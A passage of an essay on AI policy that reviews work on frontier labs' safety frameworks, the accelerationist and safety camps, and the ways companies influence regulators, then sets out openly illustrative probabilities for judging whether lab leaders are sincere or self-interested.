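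Silva's stronger point is that most frontier safety frameworks, including those modelled on Anthropic's, set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. The exceptions came from Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere. So a lab can comply fully with its safety policy while its model disadvantages Black applicants for housing or jobs. The labs could reply that discrimination law already covers this and that a safety policy should concentrate on what no law covers. That is reasonable where the law is enforced, but it lets the companies decide which harms are serious enough to stop a release.

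### Hao on the two camps

*Gods and Demons*, by the journalist Karen Hao, describes how effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began largely as a joke at the expense of effective altruists and became a movement that treats fast technological progress as a moral duty. People called the two sides of this Silicon Valley conflict "Doomers" and "Boomers". Hao judges that they were "preaching from the same bible", since both treated AGI as nearly inevitable, focused on the distant future, and claimed moral authority over AGI's development.

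Hao's judgement is based on reporting rather than a systematic sample, and it fits some people much better than others. It fits a lab founder who thinks AGI is coming and that his company should build it. Campaigners who want nobody to build superintelligence are an exception, since they ask for no control over the technology, and so are accelerationists who would publish every model's weights. A defender of the labs could add that calling AGI inevitable is a factual claim, which may be true, and that somebody will have authority over AI in any case. Hao's point still applies to the labs because they did not wait for anyone to give them that authority.

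### What policy experts mean by capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. David Sacks, by contrast, accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt start-ups.

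The interviewers also asked how companies exert influence. The most common answers were:

- setting the agenda, by deciding which problems policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13);
- academic capture, in which industry money and access shape research (10);
- managing the information that policymakers receive (9);
- cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire (7);
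- media capture (7).

Several of these routes require no bad intentions. An official who admires a famous researcher may adopt his priorities without either of them noticing, and a company that knows the most about its models will naturally supply most of the information about them. Frontier labs are especially well placed to influence government in these ways, and Anthropic's strategy of earning influence by leading the field depends on it.

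As an example of agenda-setting, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out in Vox's 2023 article that OpenAI asked for regulation of AGI, or of models above a certain threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. A counterargument is that more capable models may be more dangerous, and a threshold spares small developers. Both explanations could be true.

Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work but not how often it succeeds. The experts reported perceptions rather than measured effects, and they spoke before the federal proposals of 2026. Companies can fairly say that governments need their expertise and that taking part in lawmaking is not capture. Wei and his co-authors accept that industry has a legitimate role, and they recommend building independently funded technical expertise in government and civil society so that officials can check what companies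 tell them.

### Why motive is hard to infer

None of these studies reveals the motives of a lab's founder, and outsiders have few other ways to learn them. A founder who fears catastrophe and one who wants to be rich would both have reason to hire the best researchers, raise billions and try to influence the rules.

Founders' words are little better evidence, because companies choose what to publish, and both sides in the OpenAI litigation quoted selectively. Court records are still more useful than press releases, since an opponent can force a company to produce documents it would rather hide. Leaks often come from people with something to gain, such as the rival executives who talked to Axios about Anthropic's supposed plans for AI rule.

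Former employees have first-hand knowledge, but they are not representative of all staff. Those who leave in protest are more critical than their colleagues, who may have stayed because they agree with the company or because of their shares. People within a company also have different motives. Its safety researchers may be sincere while its sales staff see safety as branding, and both may influence the decision to release a model.

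### Acts that would tell the readings apart

An act is evidence about motive to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that a lab's leaders are sincere, self-interested, or sincere but biased by their interests. If we guess how likely each kind of leader is to do something, we can work out how the odds should change once the lab's leaders do it. The guesses below are invented.

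| Act | If sincere | If self-interested | If sincere but biased | Chance they are sincere, after the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn publicly of catastrophe | 90% | 80% | 90% | 35% |
| Refuse a large contract but keep control | 60% | 15% | 60% | 44% |
| Give outsiders a binding power to stop their models | 40% | 5% | 10% | 73% |

For the last row, the calculation is 40 ÷ (40 + 5 + 10) = 73%. A warning barely moves the probabilities from one in three. Refusing the contract reduces the probability of self-interest to 11%, but cannot distinguish the unbiased leader from the biased one, who also makes sacrifices for what he believes. To distinguish those two, we need acts that put the company's control or its place in the race at risk.

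For example, a lab could give an outside body a veto over its safety policy, and leave its board and shareholders no way to withdraw that veto. It could support a law that would be harder for it to follow than for its rivals. It could help a careful competitor that is ahead of it, as OpenAI once promised to do. Or, before testing a model, it could publish the result that would make it stop, and let somebody else judge whether that result had occurred. This last act is especially useful because people can easily reinterpret evidence after seeing it.

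The clearest evidence of plain self-interest would be private messages in which leaders estimate the danger to be much lower than they say in public. An evaluator who could choose which internal documents to read would be more likely to find such messages than one who saw only what the company selected. If the first evaluator found none, that would also be stronger evidence that none exist.

Bias would show only across many decisions. Suppose a lab faced ten close calls, and an unbiased judge had an even chance of deciding each one against the company. The chance of such a judge deciding all ten in the company's favour would be about one in a thousand. In reality, nobody knows how many close calls an unbiased judge would decide each way, and outsiders usually hear about the decisions a lab is willing to discuss. To answer a charge of bias, a lab could keep a record of every close call, including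 the arguments that lost, and let outsiders read it.
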